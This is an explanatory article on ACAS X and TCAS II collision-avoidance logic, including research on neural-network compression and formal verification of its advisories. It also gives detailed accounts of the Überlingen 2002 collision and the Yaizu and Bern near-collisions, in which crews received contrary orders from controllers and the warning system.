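Both systems first consider each threatening aircraft separately. If only one of them requires an RA, TCAS II issues it. If several require RAs in the same direction, it issues the strongest. If the directions differ, it applies further rules to find a compromise, such as passing below one aircraft and above another, but the result may not provide the required gap from every aircraft. Aircraft still coordinate in pairs.

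When several aircraft pose a threat, ACAS X judges each option by its worst score against any of them. Suppose one aircraft is converging from above and another from below. A climb scores well against the lower aircraft and badly against the upper one, while a descent does the opposite. If level flight scores moderately against both, ACAS X selects it. This method is quick to calculate, but each score comes from a table for encounters with a single aircraft, so the method ignores how avoiding one threat may affect the next few seconds with the other.

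### Where ACAS Xa stands

The first standard for ACAS Xa was finished in 2018, and a revision followed in June 2023. During development, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters. Airline pilots later used the system across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic advisories and tracking software needed further changes. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which examines a later modification for the European regulator, compares it with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

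ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, which applied from 3 November 2022, gave ACAS Xa international recognition. It also covers ACAS Xo, a set of extra modes that prevent unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or a pilot is keeping visual separation. Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now accepts it in its guidance as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1. No aircraft had ACAS Xa in service when the NTSB reported in early 2026. ACAS Xa can mostly use the existing antennas and displays, but its connections differ, so an airline may not always be able to swap a TCAS II unit for an ACAS Xa unit.

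### Compressing the table into a neural network

Researchers have also studied how to deal with the size of the tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu, the variant for drones that also orders turns, exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but some of its answers will be wrong, and a wrong answer could steer an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

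Researchers first tried to prove that the networks behaved acceptably, and used a tool called Reluplex to establish ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property of this kind is that the network always orders an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. However, the computing time for such proofs grows exponentially with network size, and the proofs do not show that the network agrees with the table everywhere.

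Christensen and colleagues instead combine a network with a small table of its known errors. The system checks the error table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there. They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one that orders turns and one that orders climbs and descents. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes each and reproduced at least 97 per cent of the original table's entries. Together, the network and error table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

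The combined system is guaranteed to match the original at every point in the table, but not for situations between the points. An earlier version of the method did cover continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and with the time to closest approach set to zero. Scale is another obstacle, because the full ACAS X tables are up to ten thousand times larger than the ones in the test. ACAS Xa does not depend on this research, since its approved design uses the table itself.

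### Searching for failures and proving safety

A network that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces any bad advice in it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for such advice in prototypes of ACAS X. They searched for near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Some failures are always possible if the other aircraft behaves strangely enough, so they looked for the most likely ones. They had a learning algorithm choose the random events in a simulated encounter and rewarded it for reaching a near collision and for choosing probable events.

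Researchers ran the search with two aircraft and with three, and also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS II did not. The FAA's developers received the results while they could still change the design. This method works with the actual software and a detailed simulation, but it cannot show that no failures remain.

A mathematical proof can show that an advisory is safe, within the proof's assumptions. Proving the whole ACAS X advisory table safe is impractical because it has 29,212,664 regions between its entries. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) estimates that there would be at least half a trillion cases to consider. Researchers instead work out the positions and speeds from which an advisory is certain to be safe. If every permitted way of following the advisory keeps the aircraft inside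 this safe region, a near midair collision cannot occur. Researchers can then compare the region with the advisories ACAS X actually gives.

The first proofs of this kind assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed. Even under that generous assumption, researchers found situations in which an ACAS X advisory was unsafe, meaning that at least one permitted response, however unlikely, could end in a near midair collision. Some such situations are to be expected, because ACAS X minimises the average penalty over many possible futures. Designers can still use the findings to check whether a different advisory would have been safe.

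Cleaveland and colleagues removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The other pilot may change vertical speed or, in one version, direction, even in whatever way makes a collision hardest to avoid. The proof requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Within that limit, they proved that a pilot who starts in the safe region always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. They did not prove that the ACAS X table will always select that manoeuvre, and the proof still assumes that the pilot who receives the advisory follows it.

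## The Überlingen collision of 2002: what the investigation found

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 with two pilots on board was carrying cargo for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev Tu-154 of the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles near Lake Constance. A Swiss centre in Zurich controlled the German airspace there under an agreement between the two countries. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, the newest version at the time.

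*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency, relies largely on recordings. Investigators combined the flight data and cockpit voice recordings from both aircraft with radar and radio recordings from the ground. Impact and fire had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS II computer, but the Tupolev's had stored data about both aircraft, which investigators recovered from its memory chip. They could therefore time most events to within a second or two.

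### The last minute

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat. An instructor in the right seat handled the radio and, in the BFU's view, was in charge of the flight. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no assigned duties. The crew noticed the Boeing on their traffic display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away. At 21:34:36 UTC (23:34:36 local time), the commander announced that it was in sight, then said the display showed no difference in height between the two aircraft.

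The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev. At 21:34:30 the copilot, who had been flying, handed control to the captain and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The traffic advisory (TA) sounded in both aircraft 12 seconds later.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Controller starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 ft |
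| 21:34:54 | Instructor tells the commander to descend | | Controller is still speaking |
| 21:34:56 | "Climb, climb"; commander pushes the control column forward | "Descend, descend" | Transmission ends |
| 21:34:58 | | Captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot's first objection | | |
| 21:35:00 | | | Audible conflict alarm sounds, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:02 | Commander pulls the column back | | |
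| 21:35:03 | | | Controller repeats the order |
| 21:35:05 | Commander pushes the column forward again | Copilot sees the Tupolev | |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 21:35:13 | | | Controller reports traffic at "2 o'clock" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb"; copilot's second objection | | |
| 21:35:30 | | Copilot calls "Descend hard"; captain pushes the column fully forward | |
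| 21:35:31 | Commander pulls the column back abruptly | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

The controller began instructing the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before they received a resolution advisory (RA) to climb. By the time the RA sounded, the instructor had already told the commander to descend and the commander was pushing the control column forward. Short accounts can leave the impression that the RA came first and the crew then chose to obey the controller instead. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a web page on the lessons of the accident, has the correct sequence in its timeline, but in the summary the FAA writes only that the crew followed the controller's instruction, "contradicting the TCAS RA climb instruction they were receiving".

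The crew had decided to descend, but the aircraft had barely begun to do so when the resolution advisory (RA) was issued. The Tupolev's TCAS II computer recorded a descent of about 155 feet per minute at that moment and only 450 feet per minute four seconds later, so the crew could still easily have reversed the descent.

The Tupolev crew appears to have hesitated. The copilot said "It says 'climb'", the instructor replied "He is guiding us down", and the copilot asked "Descend?" Three seconds after the first remark, the commander pulled the column back and the descent stopped steepening. The BFU thinks he may have been responding late to the resolution advisory or to the copilot, but that he was more likely moderating a descent begun too sharply.

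According to the BFU, the crew's disagreement about the controller's order kept them from acknowledging it. The controller therefore repeated the order, which ended the discussion. The copilot objected again when the system ordered a stronger climb, but nobody acted on his objection. The BFU thinks the instructor's authority may have discouraged the others from insisting.

The controller's traffic report made matters worse by placing the Boeing at 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot answered that it was on the left. The controller also said the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, which gave the crew good reason to keep descending if they believed it. The Boeing was already about 400 feet lower, but the Zurich radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the descent until 21:35:24.

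The Boeing's captain began to respond to the RA within two seconds and reached the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute after about 12. He could hear the controller's first order to the Tupolev, but the RA sounded during the last second of that order, and the BFU thinks he probably never connected the two. His copilot was away from his headset at the time. The crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA, as soon as the frequency was free. Both pilots began speaking at once, which made the start of the message unintelligible, and the rest coincided with another aircraft's call at the controller's second workstation. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew reacted to the message. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had acted correctly.

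Seeing each other's lights did not help the crews. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, and in darkness neither crew had any reference for judging the other aircraft's height or distance. An aircraft on a collision course stays almost still in the window and looks small until the last few seconds. When the RA came, the Boeing looked about as big from the Tupolev as a two-millimetre object at arm's length.

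The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, so its system issued an RA to climb and the Boeing's issued one to descend. If the Boeing had been higher, the Tupolev's RA would presumably have matched the controller's instruction.

### One controller, two workstations

Zurich's roster for the night had two controllers and two assistants. Once traffic thinned out, one controller usually rested in a lounge until morning. Management had known about this for years and tolerated it. On 1 July, one controller left at about 21:15 and one assistant about ten minutes later. The remaining assistant had no authority to direct traffic, so the remaining controller was responsible for all of the centre's airspace, as well as some of the duties of the supervisor and the system manager, whose shifts had ended.

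Technicians were working on the centre's systems that night to rearrange its airspace sectors, so staff switched the controllers' screens to a fallback radar mode. This removed the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) and raised the minimum horizontal separation from five to seven nautical miles. The controller knew about the larger separation but did not realise that the visual alert was missing. Neither controller had read the notices about the work, which in any case did not explain that the alert would be lost. A system manager and a technical expert had stayed in the room, and either might have helped, but nobody had told the controller what they were there to do.

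The controller also had to handle an Airbus arriving late at Friedrichshafen, which neither he nor his colleague had expected when the colleague left. The Airbus was on a different frequency, so he had to move between two adjacent workstations, whose screens showed the traffic at different scales. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen about the flight, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system at 21:23 and the backup had a fault.

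The STCA at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe alerted a controller at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. Staff there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they could not reach. The BFU defends their decision not to broadcast, since a warning might have confused everyone and nobody could establish that either crew was listening on that frequency.

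The main telephone system was technically working again from 21:34:37, and four calls arrived on it before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe. The controller answered none of them. Nobody had told him that the system was back, and by then he was either dealing with the two airliners or had returned to the Airbus. Descriptions of the telephones as simply out of service, including the FAA's, omit this.

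To preserve the required separation, the controller would have had to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did. The BFU estimates that the visual STCA would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time. The audible alarm was still connected, but it sounded only once, 11 seconds after he began to act, and he could not have learned from it that the Boeing was also descending. When he saw that the Tupolev had started down, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

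The BFU judged that the fallback radar was adequate and that one controller could normally have handled three aircraft. However, several small problems coincided when nobody else was watching the screen. The same controller had been involved in a loss of separation in May 2001, also while working alone. The BFU saw no general lack of competence in either event, but in both it saw the same organisational weakness, which was that no colleague was there to catch a mistake.

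### What the two crews had learned

Both crews had received training on TCAS II, but their manuals gave it different places among the defences against collision.

| | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Lookout and the controller's instructions are the most important means; TCAS II is an additional one | TCAS II is a last resort that overrides the controller's instructions |
| Response to an RA | A "recommendation to the crew", with the final decision left to the pilot in command | Begin the manoeuvre immediately |
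| Grounds for not following it | Not clearly defined | The crew has positively identified the other aircraft and is certain that no change of path is needed |
| Manoeuvring against an RA | Prohibited | "Never", in the operator's manual; "not recommended", in Boeing's training manual |
| Practical training | On board an aircraft on the ground | In a simulator |

The first row for the Boeing describes the operator's training as the BFU understood it. The written guidance was less strict and left the pilot some discretion. The simulator exercises had not included an RA that contradicted a controller's instruction.

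The FAA summarises the investigation as finding that each crew followed the procedures it had been trained in, which is a fair account of their priorities. One passage in the Tupolev's manual described TCAS II as a help when the crew had no contact with a controller. But the same manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA, so the crew followed one part of it and broke another. The manual did not explain which instruction to disregard when the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had ordered a climb.

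The pilots also had little experience with TCAS II. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and the operator fitted it only to aircraft flying where it was compulsory. In the first half of 2002, the commander made 12 international flights with the system and the instructor made 4. According to the operator, neither pilot had encountered a TCAS II alert in service.

A Russian rule of the air also favoured descent for the Tupolev. If two aircraft were on collision courses at the same height, the pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left was to descend, and the pilot who saw it on the right was to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. However, the BFU found that right-of-way rules played no practical role in the accident, because neither crew could judge the other's path well enough to apply them, and German rules governed that airspace in any case.

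The cockpit recording does not show why the instructor kept following the controller's order. The BFU gives three possible reasons, and more than one may have applied. He may have trusted controllers too much to question them, doubted that an RA entitled him to disobey a controller, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive an RA in the opposite direction. The third would have been especially dangerous, because a pilot who thinks of the RA as advice to one aircraft may believe that any prompt change of height will prevent a collision.

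### The causes, and a dispute about their depth

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to lose separation, and he ordered the Tupolev to descend when he could no longer preserve that separation. The Tupolev's crew followed his order and continued to descend after TCAS II had issued a climb advisory.

The investigators also identified systemic causes. They found that TCAS II was not properly integrated into the aviation system, and that the rules and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the operators were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". In Zurich, the air navigation company's management and quality assurance had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

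The manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first, yet its instructions were not to delay or modify the response to an RA. In October 2002, well before its final report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow RAs even when a controller instructed otherwise. It later called for RAs to be transmitted automatically to controllers.

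By law, the BFU could investigate only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted managers of the air navigation company of negligent homicide.

In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, an analysis for EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) compared the BFU's 19 recommendations with the causes it had identified and found that most matched. A few concerned problems the investigators had met in their own work, such as the absence of a microphone in the control room. Two others, on planning maintenance work and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any stated cause. Johnson suggests that the BFU may have recognised important hazards in these two areas without fully analysing them.

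The BFU's summary timeline begins at 21:21:50 and covers events in the two cockpits. Johnson extended it back to 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, and concluded that even this was too late, because the planning of the technical work had begun earlier. He criticises the BFU for offering little on how a centre should assess the risks before such an upgrade. The BFU did establish that the company's safety specialists had not known about the work and that nobody had assessed its risks, but it did not list this among the causes. Leaving it out was partly a choice about where to stop, because an investigator can keep asking why each condition existed, and the recordings do not determine which answer counts as the last cause.

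The BFU had stronger evidence about the cockpits than about the control room, for which it had radio and telephone recordings but relied heavily on interviews, including four with the controller. It could not establish, for example, when he first looked at the paper strips showing the two flights. The recordings prove that contrary orders can produce a collision, but one accident cannot show how often crews receive such orders or which one they usually follow.

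### What would have prevented the collision

The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their RAs accurately. EUROCONTROL specialists confirmed this for the investigation with three simulations of the recorded encounter, which also showed that the alerts had worked as designed. Standard responses from both crews would have produced the required 600 feet of vertical separation in under 20 of the roughly 36 seconds available.

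The controller's plan would also have worked if both crews had followed it. He gave the Boeing no new instruction, so under his plan it would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing. The BFU accepts that the order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS II had not reacted. In this encounter, the Boeing would therefore have been safer without the system. This is a real drawback of adding an independent source of orders, but it does not show that aircraft are generally safer without one.

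The Boeing's descent alone would also have prevented the collision, since it would have passed more than 600 feet below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. Each order was adequate by itself, and the collision required one crew to follow the controller's order while the other followed the system's.

The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the RA if the controller had remained silent. This is plausible, since they had been watching the Boeing, expected to have to avoid it and would have had no competing instruction. But the assumption is less certain than the simulations' results because it depends on what people would have done, not only on how the aircraft would have moved. The crew had never responded to a real RA, and the manual left the final decision to the pilot in command.

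The BFU doubts that the controller could have worked out and transmitted a safe instruction in time, even if he had kept watching during the last half-minute and noticed that both aircraft were descending. Its account is not entirely consistent about when he could first have recognised the Boeing's descent. In one passage it gives the radar update at 21:35:12. In another it explains that the height shown then was still within normal tolerance, so the descent became visible only at 21:35:24, which would have left him eight seconds.

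### Why the system did not reverse

A reversal could have prevented the collision without any change of mind in the Tupolev, because the Boeing's crew were following every order promptly. Version 7.0 allowed reversals, but its designers had restricted them, since frequent ones could make pilots distrust the system. The BFU lists the conditions:

- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA.
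- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.
- The new direction had to promise a larger vertical gap than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height already, in the new direction.

The last condition required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing before the Boeing's system could order a climb. The Tupolev had started about 50 feet higher but descended faster at first, and the stored data suggest that it was slightly below the Boeing after about ten seconds. Then the Boeing's system ordered "Increase descent", and as the captain complied, the height difference shrank again. The two aircraft continued down at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so the system never ordered a reversal.

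The rule therefore failed in the kind of encounter where a reversal was most necessary. Two aircraft that stay at almost the same height while both descend are on course to collide, but version 7.0 kept the original RAs because the aircraft were close in height. European analysts labelled this fault SA01. It could matter only in the rare case where one aircraft moved against its RA and the two then stayed close in height.

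If the Boeing's system had reversed its advice at 21:35:10 and ordered a climb instead of a steeper descent, a rough calculation suggests that the aircraft would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart. This assumes that the captain reacted within two and a half seconds and reached a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The Boeing would then have gained about 300 feet by the time the paths crossed, and the Tupolev lost more than 800 feet over the same period.

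Designers had developed a correction, CP 112, before the accident. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with it, the system reversed the RAs and left enough distance between the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew responded. The standard did not change until version 7.1, published in June 2008, which the FAA describes as a response to Überlingen and to a near-collision over Japan in 2001. Version 7.1 allows more reversals when one aircraft is following another up or down, so that the crew obeying the system can avoid the aircraft whose crew is not.

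## Near-collisions in which crews received contrary orders

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board passed about 135 metres apart near Yaizu, on Japan's Pacific coast. A controller had told one crew to descend, and their TCAS II had issued a resolution advisory (RA) to climb. They descended towards the other aircraft, whose crew was correctly following an RA to descend. Everyone survived, so investigators could ask the pilots to explain their actions, which the BFU could not do with the Tupolev's crew.

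### Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo to 39,000 feet while flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 feet. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a trainee was controlling both aircraft under a supervisor, and both controllers had forgotten the DC-10. When the DC-10 first called, the trainee was moving a third aircraft out of the 747's way and had just finished speaking to flight 952. Traffic later eased, but the supervisor used the lull to review the trainee's earlier work.

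The controllers' conflict alert should have appeared three minutes before the aircraft lost their required separation, but the 747's left turn near Yaizu delayed it by about two and a half minutes. The trainee then decided to have the DC-10 descend, but mistakenly addressed the order to flight 907, the 747. The 747's crew read the order back with their own flight number, and neither controller noticed the mistake.

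| Time | 747 (flight 907) | DC-10 (flight 958) | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | | | Conflict alert appears |
| 15:54:18–19 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 15:54:27 | | | Trainee starts ordering the 747 down to 35,000 ft |
| 15:54:32–34 | Captain disconnects the autopilot and lowers the nose | | |
| 15:54:34–35 | "Climb, climb, climb" | "Descend, descend, descend" | |
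| 15:54:38 | | | Trainee tells the DC-10 to turn right; no reply |
| 15:54:43 | Begins to descend | Begins to descend | |
| 15:54:49 | | "Increase descent" | Trainee orders a sharper turn; no reply |
| 15:54:55 | | | Supervisor tells flight "957", which does not exist, to descend |
| 15:55:02 | | | Supervisor tells the 747 to climb; no reply |
| 15:55:05–06 | Captain pushes the nose down further; "Increase climb" | Both pilots pull up | |
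| 15:55:11 | Passes underneath | Passes above | |
| 15:55:21 | | Crew reports the RA | |

The Commission calculated that if the DC-10's crew had promptly followed the trainee's first turn instruction, flying by hand, they would have crossed the 747's path about one nautical mile ahead of it. This supports EUROCONTROL's advice to order turns in such an emergency. However, the DC-10's crew never heard the instruction. They were responding to their RA, and the 747's radio, which was still transmitting after its crew had finished speaking, blocked the start of the DC-10's call sign.

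The pilots avoided each other by eye. The 747's captain judged that the aircraft would collide and pushed the nose down harder. The DC-10's pilots could see the top of the 747's fuselage and pulled up, against their own RA. The Commission considered this appropriate by that stage. The 747's captain estimated the vertical gap at about 10 metres. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) gives the investigators' figure of 135 metres, based on radar and TCAS II data.

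The last push injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. The cabin crew had just started serving drinks. Attendants, trolleys and passengers without seat belts rose to the ceiling and then fell, and one trolley broke through the ceiling panels and stayed there. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt.

### Why the captain did not climb

The captain assumed the controller could see all the traffic and had chosen to pass the 747 below the DC-10. The captain could see the DC-10 and believed the 747 was lower. He had already reduced thrust and lowered the nose before the RA sounded, and he feared that pulling up at 37,000 feet with little thrust would stall the aircraft. The first officer, who was watching from a seat behind him, agreed that a climb would have been extremely dangerous.

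The Commission tested this fear in a flight simulator and found it largely mistaken. Engines at full idle would have needed about 20 seconds to recover climb thrust, but the 747's had only begun to slow down and would have needed about 10. The aircraft could also have exchanged speed for height:

height gained = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2g

Here v₁ and v₂ are the true airspeeds before and after the climb, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Commission's example, a reduction from 253 to 236 metres per second, gives a climb of 424 metres, or 1,390 feet. It assumes an initial indicated speed of 290 knots, although the aircraft was descending at about 280 knots. Starting from 280 knots gives roughly 900 feet, still well above the 300 to 500 feet that an RA typically requires. In the simulator, a 747 that followed the RA reached about 37,800 feet by the time the paths crossed. The Flight Safety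 Foundation reports that the aircraft would then have passed about 1,600 feet apart vertically.

The captain had little reason to know this. His simulator training in RAs took place at 5,000 or 11,000 feet and never included a contrary instruction from a controller. He had attended a video class in 1998 in which the airline covered that danger, but the Commission doubted that one class was enough for pilots to remember it. The operations manual required pilots to follow an RA unless the captain considered it unsafe, but did not explain what "unsafe" meant.

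Late in the investigation, the first officer and the trainee pilot said the first officer had warned the captain that the DC-10 was also descending. The captain did not recall hearing it. An arrow showing the DC-10's descent appeared on the traffic display 17 seconds before the aircraft passed each other, but the crew were looking outside. In the simulator, the 747 still passed above the DC-10 if it began climbing when the arrow appeared.

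In June 2001, about a year before the Überlingen collision, the investigators blamed confused communication and manoeuvres that contradicted the warning system, and called for a study of how pilots react to its alerts (*JAL near collision report released*, The Japan Times, 2001). In their final report of 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, they asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should follow the RA when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. ICAO did so in November 2003. A Japanese appeal court convicted the trainee and the supervisor of professional negligence in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010.

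### Bern, 10 June 2011

At Yaizu and Überlingen, the controller gave an instruction before TCAS II issued a resolution advisory (RA). Near Bern, a crew was already following its RA when a controller ordered the opposite.

A Germanwings Airbus A319 was descending towards Stuttgart, and a Hahn Air business jet was climbing out of Zurich on a nearly opposite course. According to the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, a controller in Geneva cleared the Airbus to 25,000 feet by radio but entered 28,000 feet, the usual handover level, in the computer. None of the five controllers involved noticed the mismatch. Meanwhile, Geneva had cleared the business jet to 27,000 feet. When the conflict became apparent, the Airbus was on a Zurich frequency and the jet was on a Geneva one.

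| Time (UTC) | Controllers | Airbus | Business jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:36:49 | Zurich asks the Airbus to "confirm maintain" 27,000 ft | Crew begins to level off | |
| 08:36:57 | | RA to keep descending; crew complies | |
| 08:36:59 | | | RA to climb; crew complies |
| 08:37:08 | Geneva orders the jet down to 26,000 ft "immediately" | | |
| 08:37:12–13 | | Crew reports the RA to Zurich | Stops climbing at 26,650 ft and descends |
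| 08:37:25 | Geneva tells the jet to "follow TCAS" | "Increase descent" | Crew agrees, but the jet keeps descending |
| 08:37:31 | | "Climb, climb now" | New RA permits the descent |
| 08:37:35 | | Closest approach | Closest approach |

Both crews therefore received contrary orders. The controllers' instructions were compatible and would have put the Airbus at 27,000 feet and the jet at 26,000. TCAS II instead ordered the aircraft to cross, presumably because it was projecting the Airbus's descent and the jet's climb. Either plan could have worked, but the Airbus's crew followed one and the jet's crew switched to the other.

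The jet's controller had seen no flight information for the Airbus until his conflict alert appeared. He did not know which frequency the Airbus was using and had no time to consult anyone. Seventeen seconds after ordering the descent, he realised that TCAS II was probably active and told the crew to follow it.

A horizontal distance of 0.5 to 0.6 nautical miles, or about a kilometre, kept the aircraft apart. The vertical gap was 50 feet according to the radar, 130 feet according to the Airbus's TCAS II memory and 236 feet according to the conflict alert log. TCAS II reversed its orders, which it had failed to do over Überlingen, but only four seconds before the closest approach, too late to have much effect.

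Both Hahn Air pilots were qualified captains who had trained on TCAS II and knew about Überlingen. Hradecky (2013), in *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*, quotes the Board's conclusion that they were "not sufficiently familiar with dealing with TCAS". The Board rejected surprise as the cause, reasoning that pilots learn the response so that they can perform it when surprised. This argument is weak because training meant to prepare pilots for surprise can fail, as it may have with this crew.

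### Comparing the crews

| | Tupolev, Überlingen | 747, Yaizu | Hahn Air, Bern | Germanwings, Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's order | Descend | Descend | Descend | Level off |
| RA | Climb | Climb | Climb | Keep descending |
| Which came first | Controller, by 7 s | Controller, by 8 s | RA, by 9 s | Controller, by 8 s |
| Response already begun when the second order came | Descent, barely | Descent, though still climbing | Climb | Levelling off |
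| Saw the other aircraft | Yes | Yes | Only near the end | No |
| Reported the RA before passing | No | No | Only when told to follow it | Yes, after 15 s |
| Crew followed | Controller | Controller | RA for 14 s, then controller | RA |

The Commission thought the 747's captain found it psychologically difficult to reverse a manoeuvre he had begun, and the same may be true of the Tupolev's crew. But both crews near Bern changed their course of action within seconds, one towards its RA and the other away from it. Starting a manoeuvre may make a pilot reluctant to change it, but it does not determine which order the pilot will follow.

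The wording of the order may also matter. The Zurich controller phrased hers as a hesitant question, while the Geneva controller said "immediately" twice. Visual contact may matter too. The Tupolev's crew and the 747's captain could see the other aircraft. The captain relied on what he saw, although the Commission considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movements at high altitude until it is very close. The Germanwings crew looked for the jet but did not find it, so they had only their instruments to go by. Four crews are too few to separate any of these explanations from the others.

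The controller did not know about the RA when giving the contrary order in any of the three encounters. At Yaizu, the words "Climb, climb, climb" were audible behind the 747's read-back, but the supervisor remembered only something like an alert in the background. The Germanwings crew promptly reported their RA to Zurich, but the controller who had just ordered the jet to descend was in Geneva.

Controllers and TCAS II tend to agree when one aircraft is clearly higher than the other, as in an encounter near Geneva on 28 February 2005. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Rapport final No. 1974* describes an Atlas Air 747 flying 1,000 feet below a Condor 757. The 747's copilot, alone at the controls while the captain was out of the cockpit, wrongly climbed in response to a traffic advisory. Two controllers on different frequencies noticed. One told the 757 to climb, and its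 crew answered that they were already climbing in response to TCAS II. The other told the 747 to descend, which matched its RA according to a simulation. The aircraft crossed with 1,700 feet of vertical separation. Because the 757 had been clearly higher throughout, a climb was the obvious instruction for it. At Überlingen and Yaizu, by contrast, the aircraft were within about 100 feet of the same height when the RAs came, and at Bern they were about to cross.

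Pilots also disregard RAs when no controller is known to have contradicted them. On 24 May 2012 a Fokker 100 approaching Bern passed within 0.7 nautical miles and 75 feet of a helicopter. *F100 / EC45, vicinity Bern Switzerland, 2012* reports that the Fokker's crew followed neither the first RA nor the revised one. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 172129* lists the limits of see-and-avoid among the causes, since the crews had seen each other and still made no adequate avoiding manoeuvre.

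### Which encounters reach an investigator

Investigators usually become involved when people are hurt or aircraft pass dangerously close. An event may produce only an internal report if a crew follows its RA against a controller's instruction and passes 600 feet from the other aircraft, or if a crew obeys the controller and the other aircraft happens to stay out of the way. Published cases therefore over-represent crews whose choice turned out badly. Carpenter's account of monthly close encounters in the early 1990s suggests that published cases are a small fraction of the total.

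Swiss investigators reported on three of the four near-collisions described here. This may reflect Switzerland's practice of investigating such events and publishing the results more than the safety of its airspace.

Encounters that nobody investigates are also hard to reconstruct from pilots' reports, because pilots can misremember the sequence of events. The 747's pilots at Yaizu remembered receiving the controller's order before the traffic advisory, but the recordings show that the order came eight seconds after it.

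## How the written rules came to put the advisory first

In July 2002, ICAO's operating procedures for pilots did not cover a resolution advisory (RA) that contradicted a controller's instruction, which left the choice to the pilot. ICAO had specified which to follow in its training guidance, and several authorities had repeated that guidance. In November 2003, ICAO amended the procedures to require pilots to follow the RA.

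### What pilots had to go on before July 2002

The BFU collected the rules in force on the night of the Überlingen collision. ICAO's Annex 2, the rules of the air, made the pilot responsible for taking whatever action would best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on RAs. This allowed pilots to follow an RA but did not require them to. PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for operating aircraft, described the system's information as assistance and left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Pilots who left a clearance because of an RA were to return to it promptly, but the procedures did not cover how to choose between an RA and a contrary instruction.

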